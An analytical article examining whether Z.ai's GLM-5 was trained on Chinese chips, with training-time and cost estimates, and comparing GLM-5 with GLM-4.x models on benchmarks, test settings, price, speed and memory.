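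Moore Threads' white paper, *MTT S5000 Prefill as a Service 白皮书*, reports that eight S5000 cards processed 95,920.5 prompt tokens per second with GLM-5.2. The prompts were 64K tokens long, and at least half of the requests got their first token within six seconds.

This number probably includes cached tokens, which made up 90% of each prompt. If so, the cards computed about 9,600 tokens per second. The S5000 cards did only the prefill. A different GPU, listed in the white paper as "GPU A*", did the decoding, which generates the answers. Prefill depends mostly on computing power and decoding on memory speed, so the result shows that the S5000 is useful for prefill but not that it can serve GLM-5.2 well alone.

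Z.ai's strongest claim about cost is that when it served a preview of GLM-5.3-Flash on Chinese chips in August 2026, the cost was comparable to that of using Nvidia chips. Checking this would require the chips' price, their throughput and the speed each user got. Even if the claim is right, it may not apply to GLM-5, because GLM-5.3-Flash has less than half as many active parameters and needs a much smaller cache.

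Developers can also run GLM-5.3-Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950PR, but vLLM's developers have validated only one arrangement on that chip, a single server with each layer split across eight chips. vLLM's recipe page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, lists several ways to spread the model over Nvidia and AMD chips, including across many servers.

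## Whether GLM-5 was trained on Chinese chips

Z.ai has said that Chinese chips can run the finished GLM-5 model, but it doesn't appear to have said which chips trained it. Many articles state that Z.ai trained it entirely on Huawei chips. The most detailed version of this unconfirmed claim is that Z.ai used 100,000 Ascend 910B chips, no Nvidia hardware, and MindSpore, Huawei's software framework for building and training models. Details that Z.ai published about its software suggest that it probably used Nvidia chips for at least part of the training, but they don't show which chips it used for pre-training.

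### Where the claim came from

The claim that GLM-5 was trained on Chinese chips appeared shortly before the launch in a developer guide, also called *GLM-5*, that the engineer Rui Dai wrote for the coding-tool company Verdent. Dai wrote that Z.ai had trained its image generator GLM-Image on Huawei servers and was now "scaling that to a 100,000-chip cluster for GLM-5". Dai lists the cluster among facts known "for certain" from the company's announcements. The same list puts GLM-5's active parameters at 44 billion instead of 40 billion, so it isn't a reliable record of what Z.ai had announced.

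The part about GLM-Image is true. Z.ai and Huawei released that model in January 2026, and TMTPost's *Zhupu, Huawei Open China’s First SOTA Multimodal Model Trained on Domestic Chip* (2026) reports that they used Atlas 800T A2 servers and MindSpore for everything from data preparation to training. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* (2026) adds that the servers' CPUs were also Huawei's.

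The claim about GLM-5 has the same details as the GLM-Image announcement: Huawei chips, MindSpore, and no foreign hardware at any stage. The Atlas 800T A2 also contains the 910B chips named in later articles, while Dai discusses the newer 910C. Writers probably applied the GLM-Image announcement to the larger model. The source of the 100,000 figure is unclear.

By 12 February, *GLM-5*, an unofficial website about the model, included the MindSpore version of the claim. The site also lists 44 billion active parameters and describes the MIT license as "expected", so most of its text was probably written before the launch.

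Reuters reported on launch day, citing Z.ai's press release, that the model was "developed using domestically manufactured chips for inference". The wording is confusing, because "developed" suggests training, while inference means running a finished model. The phrase probably refers to chips that can run GLM-5, rather than inference chips that Z.ai used to train it. Reuters lists chips from Huawei, Moore Threads, Cambricon and Kunlunxin, which need different software, so Z.ai would have had little reason to train one model on all four.

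Coverage soon dropped the phrase "for inference". Hugging Face's *GLM-5* credits Reuters with reporting that Z.ai trained the model entirely on Ascend chips with MindSpore and "zero dependency on NVIDIA hardware". The launch-day story doesn't make that claim or mention MindSpore. Hugging Face's post adds that Z.ai hadn't confirmed the claim.

Another chain of citations also leads to no evidence for the claim. On 16 February, Machine Herald (2026) attributed the claim to the websites WinBuzzer and Digital Applied, in an article whose byline names the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. But Digital Applied's *GLM-5 Released* (2026) describes the training hardware as unconfirmed and notes that Reuters wrote "for inference". Further down, the same page still calls GLM-5 "proof that frontier AI training does not require NVIDIA hardware". Digital Applied may have originally made the claim, then corrected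 most of the page after other sites had copied it.

Machine Herald qualified the claim with the words "if confirmed independently". On 22 February, the website Intelligibberish stated the full version as fact in a post also titled *GLM-5*, including the 100,000 chips, the model number 910B and MindSpore. Z.ai's technical report had come out five days earlier.

### What Z.ai has said

In the technical report, Zeng and colleagues describe adapting GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms, but only for running the model, not for training it. They explain how they divided the model between accelerators and saved memory during training, but they don't name the accelerators. They often call them GPUs, but they also write of "Chinese GPU ecosystems", so the term doesn't show whether the accelerators were Nvidia's or Chinese.

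Z.ai publicized GLM-Image's training on Huawei hardware, but Digital Applied notes that the company made no equivalent claim for GLM-5. Training its flagship model on Huawei hardware would have been a much bigger achievement, and Z.ai had listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange only a month before the launch, so it is hard to see why the company would have left this out. If Z.ai used Nvidia chips, its silence makes sense, because a company under US export restrictions has little to gain from announcing that.

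The most direct reporting is also evidence against Ascend. In January 2026, a person familiar with the matter told the South China Morning Post that Ascend chips had worked for smaller models such as GLM-Image, but that it was not yet clear whether they could train flagship language models such as GLM-5. Z.ai released GLM-5 about four weeks later, after pre-training and several further stages. The report relies on a single anonymous source, but if that source was right, most of the training must have taken place on other chips.

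### Clues in the training software

The best technical evidence comes from the top-k operators that Z.ai tried for sparse attention during reinforcement learning (RL). Zeng and colleagues report that RL collapsed with several of them, including some written in CUDA, which Ascend chips can't run. Z.ai therefore ran at least some RL experiments on Nvidia chips or chips with a CUDA-compatible platform, such as those from Moore Threads.

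The torch.topk operator that Z.ai used instead belongs to PyTorch, a different framework from MindSpore. PyTorch can run on Huawei's Ascend chips with a plug-in, so Z.ai could still have trained on them, but the use of torch.topk contradicts the claim that Z.ai trained the whole model with MindSpore.

Z.ai generated RL attempts in the FP8 number format, which is evidence against the 910B in particular because that chip has no hardware for FP8 arithmetic. Huawei added it only in its Ascend 950 series, and the published setups for GLM-5 on its earlier servers use 16-bit or integer formats instead. A 910B could store weights in FP8 and convert them before each calculation, but the arithmetic would be no faster than at 16 bits. Nvidia's H800 calculates in FP8 directly, but Moore Threads' S5000 also supports the format, so FP8 alone doesn't prove that Z.ai used Nvidia chips.

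Other details are weaker evidence of which chips Z.ai used. Its RL framework, slime, relies on SGLang and Nvidia's Megatron. Both programs first ran on Nvidia chips, but engineers have adapted them to Huawei's Ascend chips. Zeng and colleagues also give an example with 64 accelerators in eight servers, but Nvidia and Huawei chips both come in servers of eight.

All these clues concern RL, and Z.ai could have pre-trained the model on different hardware. Even within RL, it used one set of chips to generate attempts and another to update the model, so the FP8 evidence applies only to the first set. The pre-training methods in the technical report, such as spreading layers over many chips and moving activations to ordinary memory, would work on either company's hardware.

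### Which chips Z.ai could get

Export controls are the main reason to think that Z.ai might have used Huawei chips. Z.ai's place on the US Entity List imposes a license requirement, which makes new Nvidia chips hard to buy but doesn't take away those Z.ai bought before January 2025. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* incorrectly describes the listing as a ban on access to Nvidia's H100 and H200.

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. According to The Information, as cited by KIberblick, chips abroad were crucial for Z.ai's competitor Moonshot in developing Kimi K3. The US Commerce Department restricted such rentals with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, nine months after GLM-5's release. Suppliers now need a license to ship American chips to a foreign data center if the data center gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than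 about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. Pre-training a model like GLM-5 on 750 H100s would take ten months to two years, so the limit is low enough to matter for flagship models.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person who said the rule could also push the launch of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The same person attributes the delay so far partly to better safeguards against distillation. The possible further delay suggests that Z.ai relies on American chips abroad for its largest training runs, since the rule should make little difference if Huawei chips alone were enough.

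However, GLM-5.5 is planned to have about four times as many parameters as GLM-5, so Z.ai might need foreign chips for it even if it didn't need them for GLM-5. The Business Times doesn't discuss which chips Z.ai used to train GLM-5.

### How long the training would take

The length of a training run depends on the total number of operations $C$, the number of chips $N$, each chip's peak speed $P$ and the share of that speed $u$ that it reaches in practice:

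$$T = \frac{C}{N \cdot P \cdot u}$$

Pre-training took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, according to the estimate in the section on pre-training. An H800 has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The table uses 280 trillion for the 910B, which is the speed of a slower version of the chip. The range of 15 to 35% of peak speed comes from Denain and Wu's cost estimates for Nvidia chips.

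| Cluster | Time at 35% of peak | Time at 15% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 Ascend 910B | 8 days | 19 days |
| 10,000 Ascend 910B | 81 days | 188 days |
| 5,000 Nvidia H800 | 46 days | 107 days |
| 3,000 Nvidia H800 | 76 days | 178 days |

The Ascend cluster might be less efficient, because coordinating 100,000 chips is hard and failures are frequent at that scale. But even at 5% of peak speed, it would finish in eight weeks. The estimate covers only the base model and assumes one uninterrupted run, so the real project would take longer on any of these clusters.

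A cluster of 100,000 chips would therefore have been powerful enough to train GLM-5, but far larger than Z.ai needed. Its combined peak speed equals that of about 28,000 H800s, more than five times the 5,000 in the table. A cluster of 10,000 would be more plausible, since it would train the model in about the same time as 3,000 H800s.

Cost is another reason to doubt the number. Z.ai's research compute budget for the year to mid-2025 was $216 million, which comes to 25 cents per chip-hour for 100,000 chips running all year. At Denain and Wu's H800 prices, adjusted for the 910B's lower speed, a chip-hour would cost 42 to 85 cents, so the cluster would cost roughly two to three times the budget. Z.ai could have spent more in the following year or rented the chips for only a few weeks. It could also have used part of a 100,000-chip cluster that belonged to someone else, which might explain the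 number, but there is no evidence of this.

### What other companies have trained on Chinese chips

Other Chinese developers have since trained large models without Nvidia. Chi and Xu (2026), in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, give three examples:

- China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview entirely on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips with MindSpore. The model has 285 billion total and about 17 billion active parameters, and the company released it in early December 2026.
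- Meituan finished training LongCat-2.0 on 50,000 Chinese accelerators in June.
- ByteDance pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips.

In late November, China Telecom also livestreamed the status of more than 8,000 Ascend cards for three days during training. The livestream is much stronger public evidence of training on Chinese chips than anything available for GLM-5.

These examples make it more plausible that Z.ai could have trained GLM-5 on Chinese chips. But Xing4.1-Preview has well under half as many total and active parameters as GLM-5, and both it and LongCat-2.0 came out after GLM-5. Even LongCat-2.0's cluster was only half the size of the one allegedly used for GLM-5.

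China Telecom and Huawei also had to change the software and the model's architecture to suit Ascend, which has strong overall computing power but is weaker at vector operations. The changes raised training throughput by 15 to 30%. Zeng and colleagues describe no comparable changes for training GLM-5. They did choose fewer attention heads because DeepSeek's number suited the H800 and not other chips, but they did so to reduce the computation needed for decoding.

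Chi and Xu don't mention GLM-5, although it is larger than Xing4.1-Preview and came out ten months earlier. If Z.ai had trained it on Huawei chips, it would have been an obvious example for their article about Chinese models trained on Chinese hardware. The omission is weak evidence that Z.ai didn't, since Chi and Xu don't claim to list every such model.

Z.ai's founder Tang Jie and its chief executive, Zhang Peng, don't appear to have named GLM-5's training chips since the launch either. Z.ai may have used more than one kind. For example, it could have pre-trained the model on Nvidia chips and used Huawei's Ascend chips to generate synthetic data or some of the RL attempts. Huawei's chips would then have contributed to the training, but the claim that Z.ai trained GLM-5 without Nvidia chips would still be false.

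## How GLM-5 compares with GLM-4.5, 4.6 and 4.7

GLM-5 came out seven weeks after GLM-4.7 and beat it on nearly every test Z.ai published. Some outside tests show a smaller gain or none. GLM-5's technical report understates how many features the model shares with its predecessors, because it mostly compares the new design with GLM-4.5 and skips GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7.

### From GLM-4.5 to GLM-5

The dates of the GLM-4.x models come from Z.ai's release notes, *New Released*.

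| Model | Release | Total / active parameters | Context | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 28 July 2025 | 355 / 32 billion | 128K | Reasoning, coding and agent work in one model |
| GLM-4.6 | 30 September 2025 | 355 / 32 billion | 200K | Longer context, fewer tokens per coding task |
| GLM-4.7 | 22 December 2025 | 355 / 32 billion | 200K | Preserved and turn-level thinking |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 19 January 2026 | 30 / 3 billion | 200K | Small, free version |
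| GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | 744 / 40 billion | 200K | New architecture |

GLM-4.5 could already think between tool calls, according to Z.ai's documentation page *Thinking Mode*. GLM-4.6 raised the context from 128K to 200K tokens. In Z.ai's test of 74 programming tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, GLM-4.6 used over 30% fewer tokens on average than GLM-4.5, according to the documentation page *GLM-4.6*. Z.ai published the tasks and the agents' records so that others could check the result.

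GLM-4.7 introduced preserved thinking and turn-level thinking. Its model card, *GLM-4.7*, describes both in almost the same words that Z.ai later used for GLM-5.

The smaller GLM-4.7-Flash has about 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, according to the API reseller CometAPI. AI Model Matrix's *GLM 4.7 Flash* lists its context length as 202,750 tokens. GLM-4.7-Flash was the first of these models to use MLA, and Z.ai tried out DSA on it.

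GLM-5 brought MLA and DSA to the flagship model, doubled its size, and added a larger training run and new agent RL methods. The 200K context and all three thinking modes were already in earlier versions. Zeng and colleagues accurately contrast GLM-5's 200K training stage with GLM-4.5's maximum of 128K, but readers could easily mistake the 200K context for a new feature.

### Z.ai's own results

The table adds GLM-4.6, using the scores on GLM-4.7's model card, to show how fast the series was already improving.

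| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-4.6 | GLM-4.7 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in software projects | 68.0 | 73.8 | 77.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Do the same in several programming languages | 53.8 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete tasks by typing commands | 24.5 | 41.0 | 56.2 |
| BrowseComp | Answer questions that need many web searches | 45.1 | 52.0 | 62.0 |
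| τ²-Bench | Help a simulated customer and follow company rules | 75.2 | 87.4 | 89.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 17.2 | 24.8 | 30.5 |
| The same, with tools | Answer them with search and code | 30.4 | 42.8 | 50.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 81.0 | 85.7 | 86.0 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | Solve olympiad-style mathematics problems | 73.5 | 82.0 | 82.5 |
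| HMMT November 2025 | Solve problems from a student tournament | 87.7 | 93.5 | 96.9 |
| AIME 2026 I | Solve problems from a US school competition | – | 92.9 | 92.7 |

GLM-5's largest gains over GLM-4.7 are in agent work. It completed about 14 more of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks and fixed 20 more of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Its score rose from 23.5 to 43.2 on CyberGym, where a model must trigger security flaws in real code, and from 52.0 to 67.8 on MCP-Atlas, which tests tool use over several steps.

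The AIME score barely changed because there was little room to improve. Both models miss about one of the contest's 15 problems on average. Scores on GPQA Diamond and IMO-AnswerBench also barely changed, although GLM-5 had more room to improve there.

Zeng and colleagues report that GLM-5 improves on GLM-4.7 by an average of about 20% across eight benchmarks. This is a relative increase, not percentage points, and it depends heavily on Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. GLM-5 finished with $4,432 and GLM-4.7 with $2,377, an increase of 86%. The average increase on the other seven benchmarks is about 17%. Andon Labs ran Vending-Bench, so the result is independent of Z.ai.

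The technical report also compares GLM-5 with GLM-4.7 on translation, conversation, following instructions, factual knowledge and tool calls, and GLM-5 scores higher in all five. Two of the in-house test sets, with 450 and 200 cases, consist of failures that users had reported. If many of those were GLM-4.7's own failures, these two tests were biased against it.

### Most requirements met, fewer tasks finished

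Z.ai built its own test suite, CC-Bench-V2, for more realistic programming work. Its front-end part has 220 tasks, such as building an online drawing tool. Each task has a checklist of about four requirements. A judge agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 opens the finished program, clicks through it and checks whether it meets each requirement.

| Task type | Measure | GLM-4.7 | GLM-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
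|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | Requirements met | 64.9 | 76.3 | 82.2 |
| HTML | Whole tasks finished | 35.4 | 38.9 | 52.2 |
| React | Requirements met | 49.4 | 71.0 | 70.7 |
| React | Whole tasks finished | 17.2 | 34.6 | 39.7 |
| Vue | Requirements met | 53.8 | 77.1 | 74.3 |
| Vue | Whole tasks finished | 24.5 | 32.7 | 46.9 |
| Back-end work | Tasks solved | 19.6 | 25.8 | 26.9 |
| Finding files in a large codebase | Questions solved | 47.8 | 65.6 | 64.5 |
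| Chains of dependent changes | Tasks solved | 43.0 | 52.3 | 61.6 |

Across the three front-end categories, the percentages correspond to roughly 62 finished tasks for GLM-4.7, 80 for GLM-5 and 105 for Opus 4.5. The difference is clearest in the Vue results, where GLM-5 met more of the requirements than Opus 4.5 but finished 16 of the 49 projects, while Opus 4.5 finished 23. Opus 4.5's failures must be concentrated in fewer projects. GLM-5 more often gets a project nearly right, but a single fault, such as a broken save button in a drawing tool, can make the whole project useless to the user.

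In a separate build test, 95 to 100% of GLM-5's projects started, depending on the framework, compared with 60 to 70% of GLM-4.7's. A project that doesn't start can't meet any requirements, so the higher start rate probably explains much of GLM-5's improvement in React and Vue. In plain HTML, which needs no build step, GLM-5 finished only about four more tasks out of 113 than GLM-4.7.

To test longer work, Z.ai split large code changes from real projects into chains of smaller tasks. The agent starts each task with the code it produced in the previous one, and the tests for earlier tasks run again each time, so an awkward edit early on can cause failures later. GLM-5 is 9.3 points behind Opus 4.5 on these chained tasks, compared with 1.1 points on the separate back-end tasks. Zeng and colleagues attribute the larger gap to accumulating errors.

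The judge agreed with human experts on 94% of 130 sampled requirements, and most disagreements were about visual quality. Its ranking of eight models had a correlation of 0.857 with the human ranking, so at least one model was two or more places off, assuming no ties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also drafted the checklists, although experts revised them. A Claude model might score another Claude model's code somewhat too high, but this wouldn't affect the comparison between GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.

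### What outside tests found

GLM-5 scored 50 on the Intelligence Index, eight points higher than GLM-4.7. According to Artificial Analysis' launch review, *GLM-5*, the gain came mainly from better agent work and fewer invented answers. On GDPval-AA, which covers office tasks such as making presentations and analyzing data, GLM-5's rating rose to about 1,410, from 1,198 for GLM-4.7. Under the usual formula for such ratings, GLM-5's work would be preferred to GLM-4.7's in about 77% of comparisons.

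On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the score rose from −36 to −1. The test deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. A model that answers 30% of the questions correctly and the rest incorrectly scores 30 − 70 = −40. If it instead declines half of the questions it would get wrong, it scores 30 − 35 = −5 with the same number of correct answers. Artificial Analysis found that GLM-5 improved mainly by abstaining more often. That makes its answers more trustworthy, but it isn't evidence that the larger model contains much more factual knowledge.

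GLM-5 also scored close to the leading closed models of the time on the index. *GLM-5 Scales Up*, a review from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists scores of 53 for Claude Opus 4.6, 51 for GPT-5.2 and 47 for Kimi K2.5, the previous open-weight leader. Z.ai's main results table compares GLM-5 with Opus 4.5, although Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6.

SWE-rebench, the bug-fixing test with recent GitHub issues, is less favorable. These are the results for January 2026, with the standard error between runs:

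| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.9% ± 1.1 | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.8% ± 0.9 | 58.3% |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% ± 1.2 | 50.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 41.3% ± 2.1 | 56.3% |

GLM-5 leads GLM-4.7 by 0.8 points, but the standard error of that difference is 2.4, so the test shows no measurable improvement. GLM-5 is behind in the last column, Pass@5. The percentages fit a test with 48 tasks, of which GLM-5 solved 24 at least once and GLM-4.7 solved 27. A difference of three tasks could easily be chance, though reinforcement learning can also produce this pattern by making a model's attempts more alike, so that it succeeds more reliably on some problems and never on others.

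Zeng and colleagues conclude from SWE-rebench that GLM-5 generalizes to new software problems. Its score is almost level with that of Opus 4.5, which supports their conclusion, but the results don't show that it generalizes better than GLM-4.7. They are still consistent with the four-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, because SWE-rebench has so few tasks that a true gain of that size might not show up.

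### How test settings move the scores

Agent software can change a model's score by as much as a new version does. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-4.7 scored 41.0 on Terminal-Bench with Terminus 2 and 32.8 with Claude Code. An outside leaderboard, linked from *GLM-4.7*, lists the model at 33.4. GLM-5 scored 56.2 with both programs, so it leads GLM-4.7 by about 15 points with Terminus 2 and 23 with Claude Code. The consistent score is also an improvement, because developers don't all use the same agent software.

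Z.ai removed the time limits for the Claude Code runs "due to generation speed", according to the model card, *GLM-5*. This is reasonable for measuring what the model can do, but the scores then don't reflect its slow generation, which users would notice. Z.ai also tested GLM-5 on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench with clearer instructions. It scored about 61, which isn't comparable with other models' scores on the original version.

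Z.ai wrote a prompt tailored to GLM-5 for SWE-bench. Companies often do this, and the resulting score shows what the model can achieve with careful prompting, but someone who uses a standard prompt may get a lower score.

The changes to τ²-Bench are more unusual because they affect the simulated customer, which is another language model. The original customer sometimes ended the conversation too early, so the agent failed through no fault of its own. In the retail scenarios, Z.ai now instructs the customer not to leave until the agent has completed every task correctly. This fixes the problem, but it could also give the agent a second chance after a mistake. GLM-4.7's card describes a similar change for the same scenarios, so the two models' scores are probably comparable, and GLM-5's is 2.3 points higher. Comparisons with models that other companies tested are less certain.

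GLM-5 scored 50.4 on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 43.4 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.8 on the full exam, which includes images, so their scores are not directly comparable with GLM-5's.

Z.ai's reported scores for GLM-5 differ between model cards, even though the weights are the same. SemiAnalysis notes that GLM-5's CyberGym score is 43.2 on its own model card and 48.3 on GLM-5.1's. On MCP-Atlas, the scores are 67.8 and 69.2. The CyberGym difference of about five points is larger than the gain from GLM-4.7 to GLM-5 on SWE-bench Verified.

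### Three scores for the same search test

GLM-5 scores 55.3 on BrowseComp when the search agent keeps everything in its context, and 62.0 when the agent keeps only its five most recent tool results. A third score, 75.9, also differs only in what the agent keeps in its context.

Suppose that in each round the agent writes 300 tokens of reasoning and commands and gets back a web page of 4,000 tokens. After 40 rounds, the full history takes up 172,000 tokens. If the agent keeps only the last five pages, the history shrinks to:

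$$40 \times 300 + 5 \times 4{,}000 = 32{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

The agent still has all its reasoning, so it can check which leads it has tried, but it has to reopen an old page to get another detail.

The highest score comes from adding a second rule. When the context exceeds 32,000 tokens, the agent deletes its entire tool history and starts again from the question. In the example, this would happen just after round 40. The agent loses that work, but it can escape from a wrong lead and continue for many more steps. Zeng and colleagues report that the combination beat simple deletion at every computing budget they tried.

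Elsewhere, the same report describes the setting that scored 75.9 as simple deletion, the method DeepSeek and Moonshot used, so it is unclear which method produced the score. If the combination did, GLM-5 got its best search result while using less than a sixth of its 200K context.

The labels in Z.ai's table are also misleading. The table lists 62.0 as GLM-5's score without context management, but according to the model card's footnote, the agent kept details from only the last five turns. GLM-4.7's card doesn't describe the setting for its score of 52.0. If GLM-4.7 kept its full history, the like-for-like gain is 3.3 points (52.0 to 55.3) rather than 10. With context management for both models, the gain is 8.4 points (67.5 to 75.9), although the methods may again differ.

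The technical report lists a score of 57.8 for Claude Opus 4.5 with context management, but the model card lists 67.8. One of these is probably a typo. GLM-5's lead is 18 points using the first score, or 8 using the second.

### Price, speed and memory

GLM-5 costs more per token than the GLM-4.x models. *Pricing*, Z.ai's price list from spring 2026, gives these prices per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
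|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 | $0.60 | $0.11 | $2.20 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Free | Free | Free |
| GLM-5 | $1.00 | $0.20 | $3.20 |

Output tokens cost 45% more with GLM-5 than with GLM-4.7, but GLM-5 used about 110 million of them to complete the Intelligence Index, compared with 170 million for GLM-4.7. At Z.ai's prices, that output would cost about $352 for GLM-5 and $374 for GLM-4.7. Because the input price also rose, a coding agent that reads large files and writes short edits would cost about two-thirds more to run with GLM-5, unless it also finished in fewer steps.

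Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5 (Reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives GLM-5 a median speed of 75 tokens per second across the companies that offer it. GLM-5 uses about 25% more active parameters per token than GLM-4.7, which tends to slow generation. But it wrote 35% fewer tokens on the index, so it would still finish sooner unless GLM-4.7 generated text more than 1.5 times as fast.

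The size of the weights is the main obstacle for people who run the model themselves. At 8 bits per parameter, GLM-4.7 takes up about 355 GB and GLM-5 about 744 GB. GLM-4.7's model card includes a command that splits the model over four accelerators, half as many as the standard GLM-5 setup uses. GLM-4.7-Flash would take about 30 GB.

The difference in memory use shrinks as conversations get longer. If GLM-4.7 has the same attention dimensions as GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6, one conversation of 202,752 tokens needs 76 GB of cache, compared with about 20 GB in GLM-5, including the indexer keys. GLM-5's weights take up 389 GB more, so the two models would need the same total memory at about seven full-length conversations at once, provided the server stores each cache only once. An operator running many long coding sessions could therefore need less memory for GLM-5 than for GLM-4.7, while someone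 working alone would need about twice as much.

### Why nobody can say what caused the gains

Between GLM-4.7 and GLM-5, Z.ai changed the model's size, training data, attention, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Measuring the effect of size alone would require training a 355-billion-parameter model with GLM-5's data and methods. Z.ai has not published such an experiment, which would cost millions of dollars at this scale.

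In Z.ai's smaller experiments, MLA roughly matched the older attention method, and DSA roughly matched MLA, so the new attention probably didn't raise the scores directly. It could have helped indirectly by reducing the computing power needed for long agent tasks, which leaves more for RL. Zeng and colleagues write that DSA allowed them to scale up the model and its training data. But Z.ai added DSA only after mid-training, so it can't have reduced the computing power needed for pre-training.

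The improvement from GLM-4.6 to GLM-4.7 is a reason not to credit size too much for GLM-5's gains. GLM-4.7 has as many parameters as GLM-4.6, yet it improved more over GLM-4.6 than GLM-5 did over GLM-4.7 on every test with scores for all three models except BrowseComp, or nine of ten. Gains get harder as scores approach 100, so it is fairer to compare the share of its predecessor's errors that each model removed. By that measure, GLM-4.7 still improved more on seven of the ten.

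GLM-5.1 improved on GLM-5 with the same architecture and size. It scored 63.5 on Terminal-Bench, up from 56.2, and 68.0 on BrowseComp, up from 62.0, according to results that SemiAnalysis collected. Those gains are roughly half as large as GLM-5's gains over GLM-4.7 on the same two tests.

Doubling the model's size may still have helped, because a larger model may respond better to the same RL or keep improving after a smaller one has stopped. GLM-5's base model was better than GLM-4.5's at code and factual recall but worse at mathematics, so comparing the two doesn't settle whether the larger size helped. Much of the improvement in agent work most likely came from fine-tuning and RL, with an unknown contribution from size and data.

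### Against the open models of late 2026

GLM-5 is now well behind the best open-weight models. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gives GLM-5.2 a score of 51 on version 4.1 of the index, 11 points above GLM-5.1, with MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 44. Z.ai alone has released stronger open models since those June results, so GLM-5's score of 50 on the older version 4.0 is a poor guide to where it would rank today.
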